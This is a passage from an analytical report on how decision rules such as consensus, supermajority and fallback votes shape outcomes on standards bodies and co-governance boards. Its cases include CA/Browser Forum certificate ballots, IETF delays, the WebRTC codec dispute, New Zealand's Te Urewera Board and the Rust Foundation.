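The 2019 proposal won only 35% of the issuers' votes, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). It would also have failed, 18 to 20, if the Forum had counted everyone together, but it would have passed, 25 to 20, if each software maker had held two votes. By these counts, the vote was close and the decision rule mattered. Chris Bailey of the issuer Entrust Datacard gave reasons for voting no that went beyond his company's convenience. In an email to the Forum (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*), he complained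 that the proposers had provided no full security analysis and cited a survey by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81% of responding customers opposed the change and 70% said they replaced certificates without automation.

Five months later, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September 2020 with a lifetime of more than 398 days. An issuer that broke the rule risked losing Apple's trust altogether, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020). Dean Coclin of DigiCert wrote in *One-Year Public-Trust SSL Certificates* (2020) that Apple had acted "unilaterally" after the Forum voted the idea down. He was right, but issuers could do little about it, because few websites would buy a certificate that fails on iPhones.

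The 398-day limit was already settled when the Forum voted in July 2020. On the day voting opened, Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) announced that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, intended to adopt the limit even if the ballot failed. Mozilla had also surveyed the issuers in its programme, and all of them already planned to comply by September. Issuer support rose from 35% to the 79% recorded in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020).

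Of the 20 issuers that voted no in 2019, seven voted yes in 2020, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. Those that switched to yes may not have changed their minds about the 398-day limit. The ballot also covered many other browser requirements, and putting them all in one shared document spared issuers from following a separate list for each browser. Rejecting the 2019 ballot had kept the limit at 825 days, but in 2020 the 398-day limit would apply whether or not the ballot passed. HARICA, a Greek issuer that had abstained in 2019, voted yes while still calling the 398-day limit controversial, as an email in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC31v3* (2020) thread shows.

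In practice, the 2019 defeat therefore caused only a short delay, since the failed proposal would have taken effect in April 2020 and Apple's limit began that September. A unanimity rule would have produced the same result, as would a rule that let issuers decide alone.

The 2025 vote is harder to interpret. Apple's proposal cuts the maximum certificate lifetime to less than an eighth of what it was, yet no issuer voted against it, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Entrust, SECOM and TWCA, which had voted no in 2019, abstained. Issuers may have concluded that resistance was pointless, come to agree with the change, or seen a chance to sell services that automate renewals. One issuer, Sectigo, endorsed the proposal before the vote, and its gradual timetable leaves room for changes. The first reduction is already in force. The issuer SSL.com has sold certificates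 lasting 198 days since March 2026, according to its article *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

The Forum is still useful. The security writer Scott Helme recalls that an earlier proposal for shorter lifetimes divided even the software makers, with Google and Mozilla in favour, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 against and Apple abstaining (*Ballot SC22*). While they were split, issuers could oppose the proposal much more safely. The Forum also gives outsiders one set of rules to audit. But its voting rule protects issuers only from changes that no major browser maker is willing to impose by itself.

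### When the rule decides

These disputes are famous because they were hard, so judging from them alone would overstate how often the decision rule matters. Codex adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus, and Food Safety News called the ractopamine vote a rare event. But the disputes suggest that changing the rule changes the outcome only when three conditions hold.

The choice of decision rule changes a result only when support falls between the thresholds of the rules being compared. Ractopamine, with 51% of the votes cast, passed by simple majority and would have failed under a two-thirds rule. The two treaties, at 98%, easily cleared both thresholds but fell just short of consensus. The 2025 certificate ballot, with no votes against, would have passed under nearly any rule. A board choosing between a simple majority and two thirds should therefore consider how often its members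 are likely to split 55 to 45 or 60 to 40. If there are usually only one or two firm objectors, that choice hardly matters, and the important decision is whether to allow a vote at all.

For the decision rule to change the result, the two sides must also disagree about the default, and the default must last if the board does not act. Countries that banned ractopamine were content to have no Codex standard, while exporters wanted one. The European Community was happy for banana rulings to remain unadopted. The certificate issuers liked their default just as much in 2019, but it lasted only until a browser maker replaced it, and votes on the new default then looked like agreement.

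Finally, a decision rule can determine the result only if no party can produce or prevent that result alone. Microsoft could put its format into every copy of Office, but only ISO and IEC could make it an international standard. Meat exporters could not write a Codex limit for themselves. Apple, by contrast, could enforce the 398-day limit by updating its own software. Even partial outside power can weaken a rule. After India lost the vote on the test ban, it could still withhold its ratification. The General Assembly's majority settled what the treaty said, but India kept a say in whether it would take effect.

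## How long consensus takes and how boards get out of deadlock

A decision rule can affect how long a board takes as well as what it decides. Codex failed for years to agree on ractopamine before a majority forced a vote, and WTO members still cannot agree on new appeal judges. Famous disputes are a poor guide to ordinary delay, though, because some became famous for taking so long. The IETF's public archive is a better source because it shows when each draft standard began and when its authors stopped revising it.

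### Why rivals hold out

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, uses that archive to explain why the IETF slowed down as the internet became a business. He first models a committee whose members each have their own design but must all accept the same one. Every member gains from any good standard, but the one whose design wins gains more, perhaps because it owns the patents or has a product ready to ship. The member with the best design can offer the others concessions, such as a cheap licence or a technical change, but these usually help the recipient less than they hurt the member making them.

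Suppose companies A and B are choosing between their two designs, and A's is ahead. Adopting it now is worth 16 to A and 10 to B. If they wait a month, each loses 2 to meetings and delay, and they settle on whichever design is ahead, with even odds. Waiting is worth 11 to each on average, so B does better by waiting, even though together they would get 26 by agreeing now and 22 by waiting.

A can get B to agree by giving B something worth 1, and would give up as much as 5 to settle now. If B receives most of the value of what A gives up, they will reach a deal. If B receives less than a fifth of that value, A would have to give up more than 5, so they wait.

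Some waiting is worthwhile because designs improve. If a month's work made either design worth 3 more to each company, waiting would be the right choice because it would give them 28 together. In Simcoe's model, a committee waits longer than the improvement in technology justifies only if winning brings a private benefit and concessions are costly. If either condition is missing, the committee stops at the right time.

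### Eight months

Complexity or a busy chair can also delay a standard. To separate these causes from rivalry, Simcoe compared two kinds of document that the IETF puts through the same publication process, often in the same working group. Standards specify what developers should build. Informational and experimental documents carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If rivalry causes delay, more commercial participation should slow down the standards but not the non-binding documents.

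Timothy Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts that working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up between 1993 and 2003. On average, a standard took 774 days and a non-binding document 595. He measured commercial participation by the share of company addresses on each group's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001.

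Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any change in the time non-binding documents took. The private-sector share rose by 30 points over the decade, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. The estimate falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents within the same working group, and to 4.2 when he looks at standards alone. It rises to 12.3 when he allows for authors turning contested standards into non-binding documents. Depending on the method, the rise in private-sector participation could therefore have added anywhere from four months to a year.

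The effect was strongest in the layers of internet technology where companies were competing to launch new products, and weak or absent in older layers that had already settled. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, relative to non-binding documents. Simcoe's explanation is that a large company can offer a patent licence, or support for a rival's proposal in another committee, in exchange for agreement, while a university researcher usually cannot. The five-month estimate is less certain, because it shrinks to three months and loses statistical significance in the comparison within groups. If the finding is right, community members on a mixed board may find it harder than companies to win compromises.

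Simcoe doesn't conclude that the delay was bad. Users may benefit from a slower, smoother change, and he has no good measure of the standards' quality. He also doesn't compare the IETF with a body that votes, so the eight-month delay reflects the effect of higher stakes under consensus and can't show whether voting would be faster. Companies that care enough to hold up a consensus might spend just as long recruiting votes.

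Voting does not guarantee speed. The IEC, whose national members vote on drafts, reported in 1991 that a standard took 87 months on average (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*). By 1999 it was advertising that it finished a fifth of its standards in under three years.

### What people inside international organisations think

Some intergovernmental organisations vote and others need consensus, which allows a rough comparison between the two rules. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) used a survey to rate 49 international organisations on how well they solve problems and how legitimate their decisions seem. Respondents who worked in organisations with consensus rules rated their organisations lower on solving problems, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026),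 a self-described rough research note.

The survey measures opinions, and organisations do not get their rules at random. Forethought's review also notes that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity, and security may be a harder subject. Organisations where diplomats deliberated more scored better on both measures. This result is useful whatever the rule, and it fits the laboratory evidence that boards can protect discussion without giving everybody a veto.

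Governments have nevertheless moved towards consensus. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in its use. If consensus is slower, governments must be getting something else from it, such as protection from being outvoted, which persuades them to join.

### Waiting or tossing a coin

Boards can deadlock because members want different decisions, or because some want no decision at all. Most ways out work only in the first case. *Voting War of Attrition* (2019) models committees whose members keep voting until one side gives in, but it leaves out members who like the default and are content to wait forever.

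Farrell and Simcoe study the first case, in which two companies each know how good their own design is but not how good the other's is, and both would rather have either design than none. The company with the better design gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and its design becomes the standard. But everybody goes without a standard until one company concedes.

Tossing a coin ends the wait but may pick the worse design. Their formula can be used to compare tossing a coin with waiting for consensus. The table scores each method against choosing the better design at once, assuming that a design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from worthless to excellent.

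| How much more the winner gains than the loser | Waiting until one side gives in | Tossing a coin at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 88% | 75% |
| 2 times as much | 80% | 75% |
| 3 times as much | 69% | 75% |
| 5 times as much | 55% | 75% |

When the winner gains at least about 2.4 times as much as the loser, tossing a coin works better than waiting for one company to drop out. Combining the two methods can work better than either alone. If the board lets the contest run for a while, a company with a weak design will probably drop out. If neither company does, both designs are probably good and it matters less which one wins, so the board can toss a coin then.

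A neutral member with the deciding vote can break a deadlock as the coin does, without knowing anything about the technology. If the camera board's companies deadlocked over two ways of encrypting records, the government members could wait six months and then pick one.

It is hard to get companies to agree to settle a deadlock by coin toss. Farrell and Simcoe expect them to accept one only before they know how strong their proposals are, because a company that knows its design is good would rather go on fighting. In the model in *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device*, evenly matched rivals will agree to a coin flip, but a much stronger rival will not. A board that wants a lottery should probably write it into its founding rules.

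### An agreed way to stop agreeing

The IETF published a set of such procedures in 2004, but left each working group to decide whether to use them. Hardie (2004), in *Alternative Decision Making Processes for Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF*, offers four methods for a group that agrees it must choose one proposal and cannot agree which:

- Five outsiders who have not posted to the group's mailing list for a year study the proposals for a month and rank them. If more than five volunteer, a random draw picks the team.
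- A mixed team does the same, with six outsiders and one representative of each proposal.
- A random draw picks one volunteer from among the group's own participants, and that person decides alone.
- If the choice has no technical content, such as which of several equally good labels to use, a random draw settles it.

The two review teams combine their rankings by instant-runoff voting. The proposal with the fewest first-choice votes drops out, and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot, until one proposal has a majority. Hardie also requires a written draft for every option, including "do nothing", so people who prefer the default have to make a case for it.

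A group can use these methods only if it has rough consensus to do so. Hardie acknowledged that people who cannot agree on a technical question may not agree on a procedure either. He hoped that everyone would realize, when asked to use the methods, that the alternative to compromise was failure. The procedures are still labelled experimental. A group that Hardie co-chaired tried to use them but could not reach rough consensus to do so.

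### The two video formats

That group was writing rules for WebRTC, which lets people make video calls inside a web browser. Two browsers can show each other video only if they support the same codec, a method of compressing video. One camp wanted H.264, which existing conferencing equipment used, and the other wanted Google's VP8, which was free of royalties.

The chairs had warned in 2013 that they would propose Hardie's procedures if the group deadlocked, according to the mailing-list thread *Video Codec Selection Plan*. webrtcHacks, a site for developers, reported that at the November meeting in Vancouver the chairs asked people to raise their hands for each codec they could accept, even if they preferred the other. Neither codec had consensus.

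Two weeks later the chairs dropped the outside review team because they believed the group would refuse it. They instead proposed a ranked ballot of the group's own participants (Westerlund 2013, *Proposed Video Selection Process*). Anyone who had attended a session or sent one email to the list by the previous day could vote, which kept out new recruits. The ballot still needed rough consensus to go ahead.

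Many objections came quickly in the 2013 thread *Alternative decision process in RTCWeb*, where one participant wrote, "Working groups don't vote." Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that the vote would change nothing if a browser maker with 30% of the market refused to use the winning codec. Ted Lemon suggested asking whether the group would accept a coin toss.

The binding ballot became a straw poll, which the IETF (2013) kept open until 12 January 2014. The poll did not break the deadlock. According to the chairs' message, which Holmberg (2014) endorsed in *Video codecs and the staw poll*, VP8 and H.264 each had the support of well over half the participants and drew similar numbers of objections. The chairs postponed the question until the autumn so that the group could finish its other work.

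In November 2014, the group reached rough consensus on requiring both codecs. Under the compromise in *MTI Video Codec*, browsers and other full WebRTC devices had to support both, though the IETF would drop one requirement for non-browser devices if either codec proved royalty-free. Other products that worked with WebRTC could use any codec. The compromise included each camp's preferred codec and limited the burden on companies that didn't make browsers.

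Several companies still objected. Martin-Cocher (2014), writing from BlackBerry but speaking only for herself, opposed the text in *confirming sense of the room* and quoted two other objectors. Krasimir Kolarov of Apple could not support the text because a patent holder had declared itself unwilling to license technology the standard needed. Bernard Aboba predicted that device and application makers would widely ignore a rule requiring them to maintain two codecs. The chair answered that the patent worries were well known and that people in the room had still favoured the compromise.

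The published standard, Roach (2016), *WebRTC Video*, requires browsers to support both codecs. Bortzmeyer (2016), *RFC 7742 : WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements*, describes the choice as more political than technical. That is fair, but it let compliant browsers call one another, which a year of argument over the better codec had not done. Adopting both options works when they can coexist and the burden of supporting both is acceptable. The camera board could support two encryption methods, for example, but it could not both delete records after 30 days and keep them.

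### When the chair writes the compromise

Sometimes each side would accept a compromise but fears that proposing it will look weak, so a chair can propose it for them. In December 1991, after five years of trade talks, the head of GATT, Arthur Dunkel, issued a complete draft agreement that filled in the points governments had not settled. Much of it survived into the agreements that created the WTO. But the European Community and the United States reopened the section on farming and settled it between themselves in 1992, so the chair's text constrained weaker members more than strong ones.

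Jaap Ramaker, the chair of the nuclear test ban talks, also wrote a compromise text in 1996. Most governments accepted it, but India preferred no treaty to that one. A chair's text helps when all the parties want a deal but none wants to be the first to compromise.

### Giving up

A board can also give up on reaching agreement. In 2011 the W3C set up a group to write a standard for Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to follow the user around the web. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates disagreed about what websites would have to stop doing, and about whether a browser could turn the setting on by default. The main US coalition of advertising trade groups left in 2013, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a standard.

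Advertisers could accept that outcome because websites could still ignore the setting. W3C's procedures allow a vote when discussion is exhausted, but a vote could not have made websites comply. Apple and Mozilla began to block many tracking cookies in their browsers. As with the certificate limits, the shared process failed and the decision passed to companies that could act without it.

A board that votes can get as stuck as one that uses consensus if the threshold for approval is high. The engineers writing a standard for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, disbanded in January 2006 because neither of two rival designs could win the required 75% of the vote.

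### Does a fallback vote help?

A board that wants to avoid deadlock can set a date after which it will vote. Supporters expect the date to push both sides towards a compromise, while critics expect the majority to wait for the vote instead of negotiating. Who is right depends largely on how far away the date is.

Suppose the camera board's decision will apply for the next 60 months, and a simple majority will impose the 30-day limit if talks fail. Until then there is no limit. Under a 30-day limit, each community member gains 1 a month and each company loses 1. Under a 60-day compromise, each community member gains 0.75 a month and each company loses only 0.5. If the board adopted the compromise today, each community member would gain 45 over the 60 months and each company would lose 30.

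| Vote takes place after | Community members' gain from waiting | Companies' loss from waiting | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54 | 54 | Community members wait for the vote |
| 20 months | 40 | 40 | Both sides accept the compromise now |
| 40 months | 20 | 20 | Companies refuse the compromise |

In this example, both sides prefer the compromise only if the vote is between 15 and 30 months away. If the vote is sooner, the majority would rather wait for it, and if it is later, the minority would rather delay. Boards will rarely know these numbers, which differ between disputes, so a single deadline for every question will be wrong for some.

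Direct evidence on fallback votes is thin. In the Rome experiment, about half the groups that could decide by majority skipped discussion when it cost money, which supports the critics. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides evidence against them. Its members hold votes roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, yet its executive board tries to reach consensus and seldom takes a formal vote. Forethought quotes a 1980 legal study that found that the most efficient agencies used weighted voting and also had the most consensus. But these agencies had narrow tasks and objective criteria for their decisions, so they may have had less to disagree about. Their members also knew who would win a vote, so the apparent consensus may have been weaker members giving in early.

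Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, had a fallback that let a majority wait out a minority. Under its early rules, an important decision needed the United States' votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so at least some European members had to agree. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, and the United States no longer needed any European votes. European members could delay a decision for two months but not stop it, so the United States had little reason to offer much for their support unless it was in a hurry.

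The camera board could lower its threshold more gently, for example by requiring 9 of the 12 votes in a proposal's first year and 8 after that. The seven community members would find agreement easier to reach after the first year, but they could not win simply by waiting, because they would still need at least one other member's vote.

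## Boards where community members hold most seats but seldom vote

A fallback vote most helps the side that expects to win it. The camera board's seven community members would win any simple majority vote, but their extra seats may give them very little extra influence if the board decides by consensus or sets a high threshold for the fallback vote. New Zealand's Te Urewera Board has worked under such rules since 2014.

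### What six seats out of nine can do

Te Urewera is a large area of forested mountains in New Zealand's North Island and the homeland of Tūhoe, a Māori people. In 1954 the government turned most of Tūhoe's traditional lands into a national park without consulting them. The two sides settled Tūhoe's historical claims in 2013, and the *Te Urewera Act 2014* ended the land's national park status. Te Urewera became a legal person that owns itself, and a board acts on its behalf.

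For the board's first three years, Tūhoe and the government appointed four members each. Since 2017 the trustees of Te Uru Taumatua, the Tūhoe tribal authority, have appointed six members and the Minister of Conservation three. According to the explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill*, members must serve Te Urewera, not the people who appointed them. But under the Act, whoever appointed a member can remove that member at any time, which makes it harder for members to ignore the appointer's wishes.

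The Act sets out three stages for reaching a decision. On the most important matters, such as the management plan, bylaws and proposals to add land, the board must first try to reach unanimity. If the chair thinks this is impracticable after reasonable discussion, the board can decide by consensus instead. All other decisions start at the consensus stage. Consensus means "the absence of a formally recorded dissent from a member present", so members can't block a decision if they are absent or if they object without having a dissent recorded. If consensus proves impracticable, the chair may call a vote. The chair may appoint a mediator at any point.

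A proposal that goes to a vote needs the support of at least 80% of the members present and voting, including at least two of the minister's appointees. If all nine members vote, 80% means eight votes:

| Tūhoe appointees in favour | Minister's appointees in favour | Share of nine votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 67% | Fails |
| 6 | 1 | 78% | Fails |
| 6 | 2 | 89% | Passes |
| 5 | 3 | 89% | Passes |
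| 4 | 3 | 78% | Fails |

The six Tūhoe appointees can never pass a proposal on their own, however few members attend, because it also needs votes from two of the minister's three appointees. When all nine members vote, any two can defeat a proposal by voting no. Two of the minister's appointees can also defeat it by abstaining, because that leaves only one who could support it. If two Tūhoe appointees abstain, the other seven members can still pass the proposal.

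Tūhoe gained two more seats in 2017, but a united Tūhoe side still needs two government votes to win, down from three on the original board of eight. Under a simple majority rule, it would have gone from needing one government vote to needing none.

The procedure does give the majority one advantage, because the chair must always be a Tūhoe appointee and only the chair can call a vote. The chair can call a vote and win it by 8 to 1 when the only objector is one of the minister's appointees, but can let an objection stand by declining to call a vote when the only objector is a Tūhoe appointee.

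The national park's 2003 management plan stayed in force until the board approved its own, so delay initially favoured the government's way of running the forest. The board has since replaced that plan with one called Te Kawa o Te Urewera.

### Two years without an annual plan

The board sets policy, but the chief executive of Te Uru Taumatua and the director-general of the government's Department of Conservation are responsible for the daily work. Each year they must write an operational plan together and submit it to the board. Tūhoe's majority on the board does not help at the drafting stage, where each side has one representative and there is no vote to settle disagreements. Each side also decides how much money to provide, and the Act requires the two officials to carry out the plan only as far as the money allows.

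The two sides disagreed, and there was no approved plan for 2021/22 or 2022/23, according to *Case brief* (2025), a summary by the law firm Franks Ogilvie of the court case that followed. In 2022 the board announced that it would demolish 43 government-owned huts in the forest. Hikers, hunters and Tūhoe families used the huts, except for nine reserved for conservation staff.

Te Uru Taumatua had 29 of the forest's 53 huts burned down that October, with the director-general's support (Gisborne Herald, *Judge rules Urewera hut destruction decision-making process unlawful*, 2023). Wharenui Tuna, a Tūhoe man who had used the huts since childhood, won a court order stopping the demolitions. Somebody destroyed as many as ten more huts anyway. Te Uru Taumatua denied responsibility and referred the matter to the police.

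In December 2023 the High Court ruled that the decision to demolish the huts was unlawful. The Act allowed demolition only under an annual plan, and there wasn't one. The parties had tried to fix this by adopting a plan more than a year after the period it covered had ended, which the judge called "a striking example of reviewable error". The board had also failed to show how losing the huts fitted its duties to protect wildlife, Tūhoe identity and public access. The court ruled against Tuna on one point, finding that the board had no duty to consult anybody beforehand.

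In June 2024 the court declared the decision-making unlawful but refused to order a stronger remedy. By then the parties had agreed on a valid annual plan, which included finishing the removal of the huts, according to a statement by the board and Tūhoe in Scoop's *Te Urewera Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution*. The Gisborne Herald reported that an appeal and a cross-appeal reached the Court of Appeal, but the parties abandoned both.

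A voting rule other than consensus would probably have led to the same decision on the demolition, because the director-general supported it. The deadlock was over the annual plan, where each official could hold up the other. In years without an agreed plan, the Act leaves the government residual powers, including over its own property in the forest. A more neutral default would be to keep last year's plan in force until the officials agree on a new one, as the Act did with the old management plan.

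The case also shows that six community seats do not necessarily represent everyone in the community. Tuna told the court that Te Uru Taumatua had voted on the huts under general business at the end of a meeting in May 2022. The representative from Waimana, Tuna's home area, abstained because nobody had given notice of the item, according to Waatea News' *Court stops burning of Urewera huts* (2022). If that is right, the disagreement within Tūhoe came up before the matter reached the board, where the six appointees could present one position. Another dispute about Te Uru Taumatua's accountability reached the Supreme Court of New Zealand in *Nikora v Kruger* (2024), over whether the Māori Land Court has jurisdiction over trusts of this kind.

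Neighbouring tribes have no seats on the Te Urewera board, although it must consider their relationship with the land. In April 2026 a trust representing tribes around Wairoa objected to a government decision to hand six more reserves to the board. The trust fears weaker oversight and the loss of customary access, according to Waatea News' *Calls Grow to Sack Goldsmith as Te Urewera Decision Sparks Iwi Backlash* (2026). Adding community seats may only shift such disputes to which community should fill them.

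Since the ruling, the two sides have set up more ways to talk outside the board. The board meets four times a year, whereas a committee of senior officials meets monthly and is the department's main forum for operational matters with Te Uru Taumatua (Department of Conservation, 2026). The Act also called for an independent review of the whole arrangement after five years. Reviewers began it in 2019–20 but never finished. The chair of the Tūhoe trustees and the minister must agree on the timing of any later review, so either can delay it.

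### Who has the money and the staff

Before the settlement, the government offered Tūhoe joint management on the Australian model, but not ownership of the land. Lyver, Davies and Allen (2014), in *Settling Indigenous Claims to Protected Areas*, compared that model with what Tūhoe wanted. They studied the laws and leases of three Australian parks and in 2010 took Tūhoe and other Māori representatives on a 12-day tour to meet the Aboriginal owners.

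In all three parks, trusts of Aboriginal landowners hold the land and lease it to the government for 99 years, and Aboriginal owners hold most board seats. But at Uluru-Kata Tjuta and Kakadu, the board must act with a federal official, the Director of National Parks, and is subject to the minister's authority. Lyver and colleagues therefore class these two boards as advisory. The board at the third park, Nitmiluk, can act independently of the parks agency. The territory's chief minister can give it directions, except on certain matters such as protecting sacred sites. The visitors thought all three parks were a poor fit for what they wanted. The study recorded their impressions and did not measure how well the parks were run.

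A later official inquiry, the Senior Advisory Group's *Advice to the Minister for the Environment* (2021), reported similar problems at Uluru-Kata Tjuta, Kakadu and a third federal park, Booderee. The group heard that officials in Canberra had often overridden the Aboriginal owners on important issues or had never asked them. It found that there was almost no trust in the parks agency, and that years of underfunding and broken promises about jobs had made this worse. It advised the government to move jobs and decisions from Canberra to the parks.

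Holding most of the seats still gives community members some influence. In 2017 the board of Uluru-Kata Tjuta, where the Aboriginal owners nominate eight of the 12 members, voted unanimously to ban visitors from climbing the rock, as the owners had wanted for decades. The climb closed in October 2019. By then fewer visitors were climbing, and the park's management plan already provided for a closure, so the board was not opposing the agency that had to enforce the ban. The inquiry also noted that owners who felt ignored had closed parts of the parks themselves, a power that does not depend on the board.

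Control of the staff can matter more than a seat on the board. *It's about getting the right people back on the right country!*, by the anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith, draws on about 15 months of fieldwork at a park in northern Queensland that the state and an Aboriginal corporation manage together. Shortly before she arrived, a state ranger had dismantled some old cattle yards to make room for staff housing. The ranger had asked a more senior state manager but not the corporation's full board. This happened in the wet season, when only state rangers were working in the park, and the Aboriginal owners were outraged when they found out. Reardon-Smith concludes that funding and control of the work programme keep the state the stronger partner.

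In Te Urewera, the community's own authority, Te Uru Taumatua, carries out the work, and the Department of Conservation (2026) describes its part as "a supportive role". This may matter more to Tūhoe than their fifth and sixth seats. It also meant that the community's workers, not the state's, were able to burn buildings before the paperwork was in order. The work still depends partly on government money. In Scoop's *Accountability Needed Over Disastrous Failure To Care For Te Urewera*, the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group critical of the arrangement, puts the department's payments to Te Uru Taumatua at about NZ$2.1 million a year.

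The Waikato River Authority oversees the restoration of New Zealand's longest river. River tribes appoint five of its ten members and the government appoints the other five, and each side has a co-chair. Even under simple majority rule, neither side could pass anything without a vote from the other. The tribes' position is formally weaker than Tūhoe's, but the government committed NZ$210 million over 30 years to a clean-up fund that the authority runs. The authority's strategy for the river also overrides national policy statements that conflict with it. A community with five of ten seats on a board with guaranteed money and legal force may achieve more than one with six of nine seats on a board whose funders decide each year what to give.

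### What carries over to technology

Te Urewera is a forest, so the government cannot move it to a friendlier board, and only an Act of Parliament can remove land from it. A company can often leave a technology board, so a community majority is probably worth less there unless a law binds the company. The lesson about money and staff applies more easily to technology boards, since companies usually employ the people who build and run the technology.

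Open-source software communities have some protection because anyone can copy the code and continue without the sponsors. In 2021 Amazon Web Services, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla launched the Rust Foundation to hold the trademarks and pay for the infrastructure of Rust, a programming language that volunteers and company engineers develop. The first board had five directors from the companies and five from the Rust Project, the community that maintains the language. A resolution needs a majority of each group, so the companies gain no power over the maintainers by adding directors.

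The maintainers' best protection is that the project's own teams, not the board, decide the design of the language. The teams normally use a form of consensus in which nearly every member must sign off and no registered concern may remain open. The maintainers therefore fully control the subject they care most about, and have half the power over money and trademarks. Tūhoe have no comparable subjects that they decide alone on their board.

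Even so, the Foundation's community directors could not always speak for the community. In April 2023 the Foundation published a draft policy on the use of Rust's name and logo. Many developers thought it would restrict ordinary things like naming a software package or running an event. The Foundation apologised for its handling of the draft and did not publish a new version until late 2024. Because the draft was out for public comment, the objections arrived before the policy took effect, whereas objections in Te Urewera, where the board had no duty to consult, arrived after the fires.

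### Does consensus give the majority away?

Critics of an arrangement like Te Urewera's can argue that the community spent decades winning control and then gave it up in the detailed terms. Under the Act, two government appointees can block anything that six Tūhoe appointees want. Tūhoe's negotiators had asked for much more than they got. The criteria that Lyver and colleagues recorded included full governance of the park and an unencumbered right to manage it.

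Supporters can answer that the community prefers to decide by consensus. The Act lets the board express Tūhoe concepts of management. Ruru (2014), in *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*, points out that almost no other New Zealand public body could do this at the time. Many of the criteria Tūhoe brought to the negotiations came out of a long process of tribal consensus. Their chief negotiator, Tāmati Kruger, said they wanted "interdependence" with the government, not independence from it.

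This is a good reason for a community to practise consensus but a weak one for giving up the power to vote. A majority that can win any vote can still talk until everybody agrees, and can stop if the other side abuses its patience. It loses that choice once the law requires 80%. Tūhoe institutions have also used voting, if Tuna's account of the hut decision is accurate.

The stronger defence is that the government would probably have refused a board that could outvote it, or would have paid less towards one. The Act lets each side decide how much to contribute, so Tūhoe could win a vote by 6 to 3 and then have no money to carry out the decision. A high threshold at least gets the government to raise its objections in the meeting, where a mediator can work on them. This argument is convincing only while the community needs the other side's money, so a community with its own income would have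 less reason to accept the 80% rule.

### Who speaks under each rule

Supporters of consensus also claim that it helps people with less status to be heard. In the best-known test, published in 2012, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied how men and women talk in groups. They asked 94 groups of five, each with zero to five women, to agree on a fair way of redistributing income, and the choice affected participants' earnings. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous. The researchers recorded how long each person spoke and asked participants who had been the most influential.

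Women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when there were few women and the group had to be unanimous, and when there were many women and the group decided by majority. A group that needs everyone's agreement has to listen to a lone woman, while under majority rule the men can ignore her. When women are in the majority, a unanimity rule helps the outnumbered men in the same way.

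If the result applies to other differences in status, it supports consensus on boards where community members are a small minority, and majority rule on a board where they hold six of nine seats. Requiring unanimity there would mostly amplify the three government members' voices, and officials and company lawyers already tend to arrive more confident and better briefed. But the experiment involved strangers who met once, and Tūhoe leaders with decades of negotiating experience may not need a rule to make them speak up.

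### Protecting groups without giving everyone a veto

A board can protect each group without letting any single member block a decision. Te Urewera's fallback vote partly does this by requiring support from two of the minister's three appointees, a majority of that group. Tūhoe's only protections are the 80% threshold and the chair's control over when to vote. If three Tūhoe appointees miss a meeting and the other six members are enough for a quorum, the minister's three appointees need only two Tūhoe votes to reach 80%.

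The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers, each with a third of the votes. A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so timber companies can't win by recruiting more timber companies. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half, which stops well-funded organisations in Europe and North America from dominating the social chamber.

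The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has a board with 20 voting seats. Its members look for consensus first. If they have to vote, a motion needs support from two thirds of each of two ten-member groups. One group has eight donor governments, a private foundation and a business representative. The other has seven governments from countries that carry out the programmes and three members from civil society, one of whom represents people living with the diseases.

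| Body | Community share | What a vote requires | Community members needed to block, if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera Board | 6 of 9 seats | 80% of the votes, including two of the minister's three appointees | 2 |
| Rust Foundation, at its launch | 5 of 10 seats | A majority in each of two groups | 3 |
| Forest Stewardship Council | A third of the votes, in the social chamber | A majority in each of three chambers | Half the social chamber's votes |
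| Global Fund | 3 of 20 seats | Two thirds in each of two groups of ten | All 3, plus one government |

Community members cannot pass a proposal alone on any of the four boards, even where they hold two thirds of the seats. They can block proposals, which is most useful when they prefer what happens if the board makes no decision. Tūhoe can stop a new road or a commercial concession in Te Urewera because Te Urewera Act bans these without the board's permission. They cannot get money or an annual plan by blocking proposals.

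How a board divides its members into voting groups can matter as much as how many seats it gives the community. The Global Fund's three civil society members share a group of ten with seven governments, and the group needs a two-thirds majority to approve a decision. The three can therefore be outvoted whenever the governments agree, including on how governments treat patients. If the three had their own group under the same rule, any two of them could block a decision.

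## Whether members who lose a vote stay and comply

Supporters of consensus warn that outvoted members can refuse to comply or leave. Some do, but so do some members who want change and cannot get a board to agree to it.

### When it pays to obey

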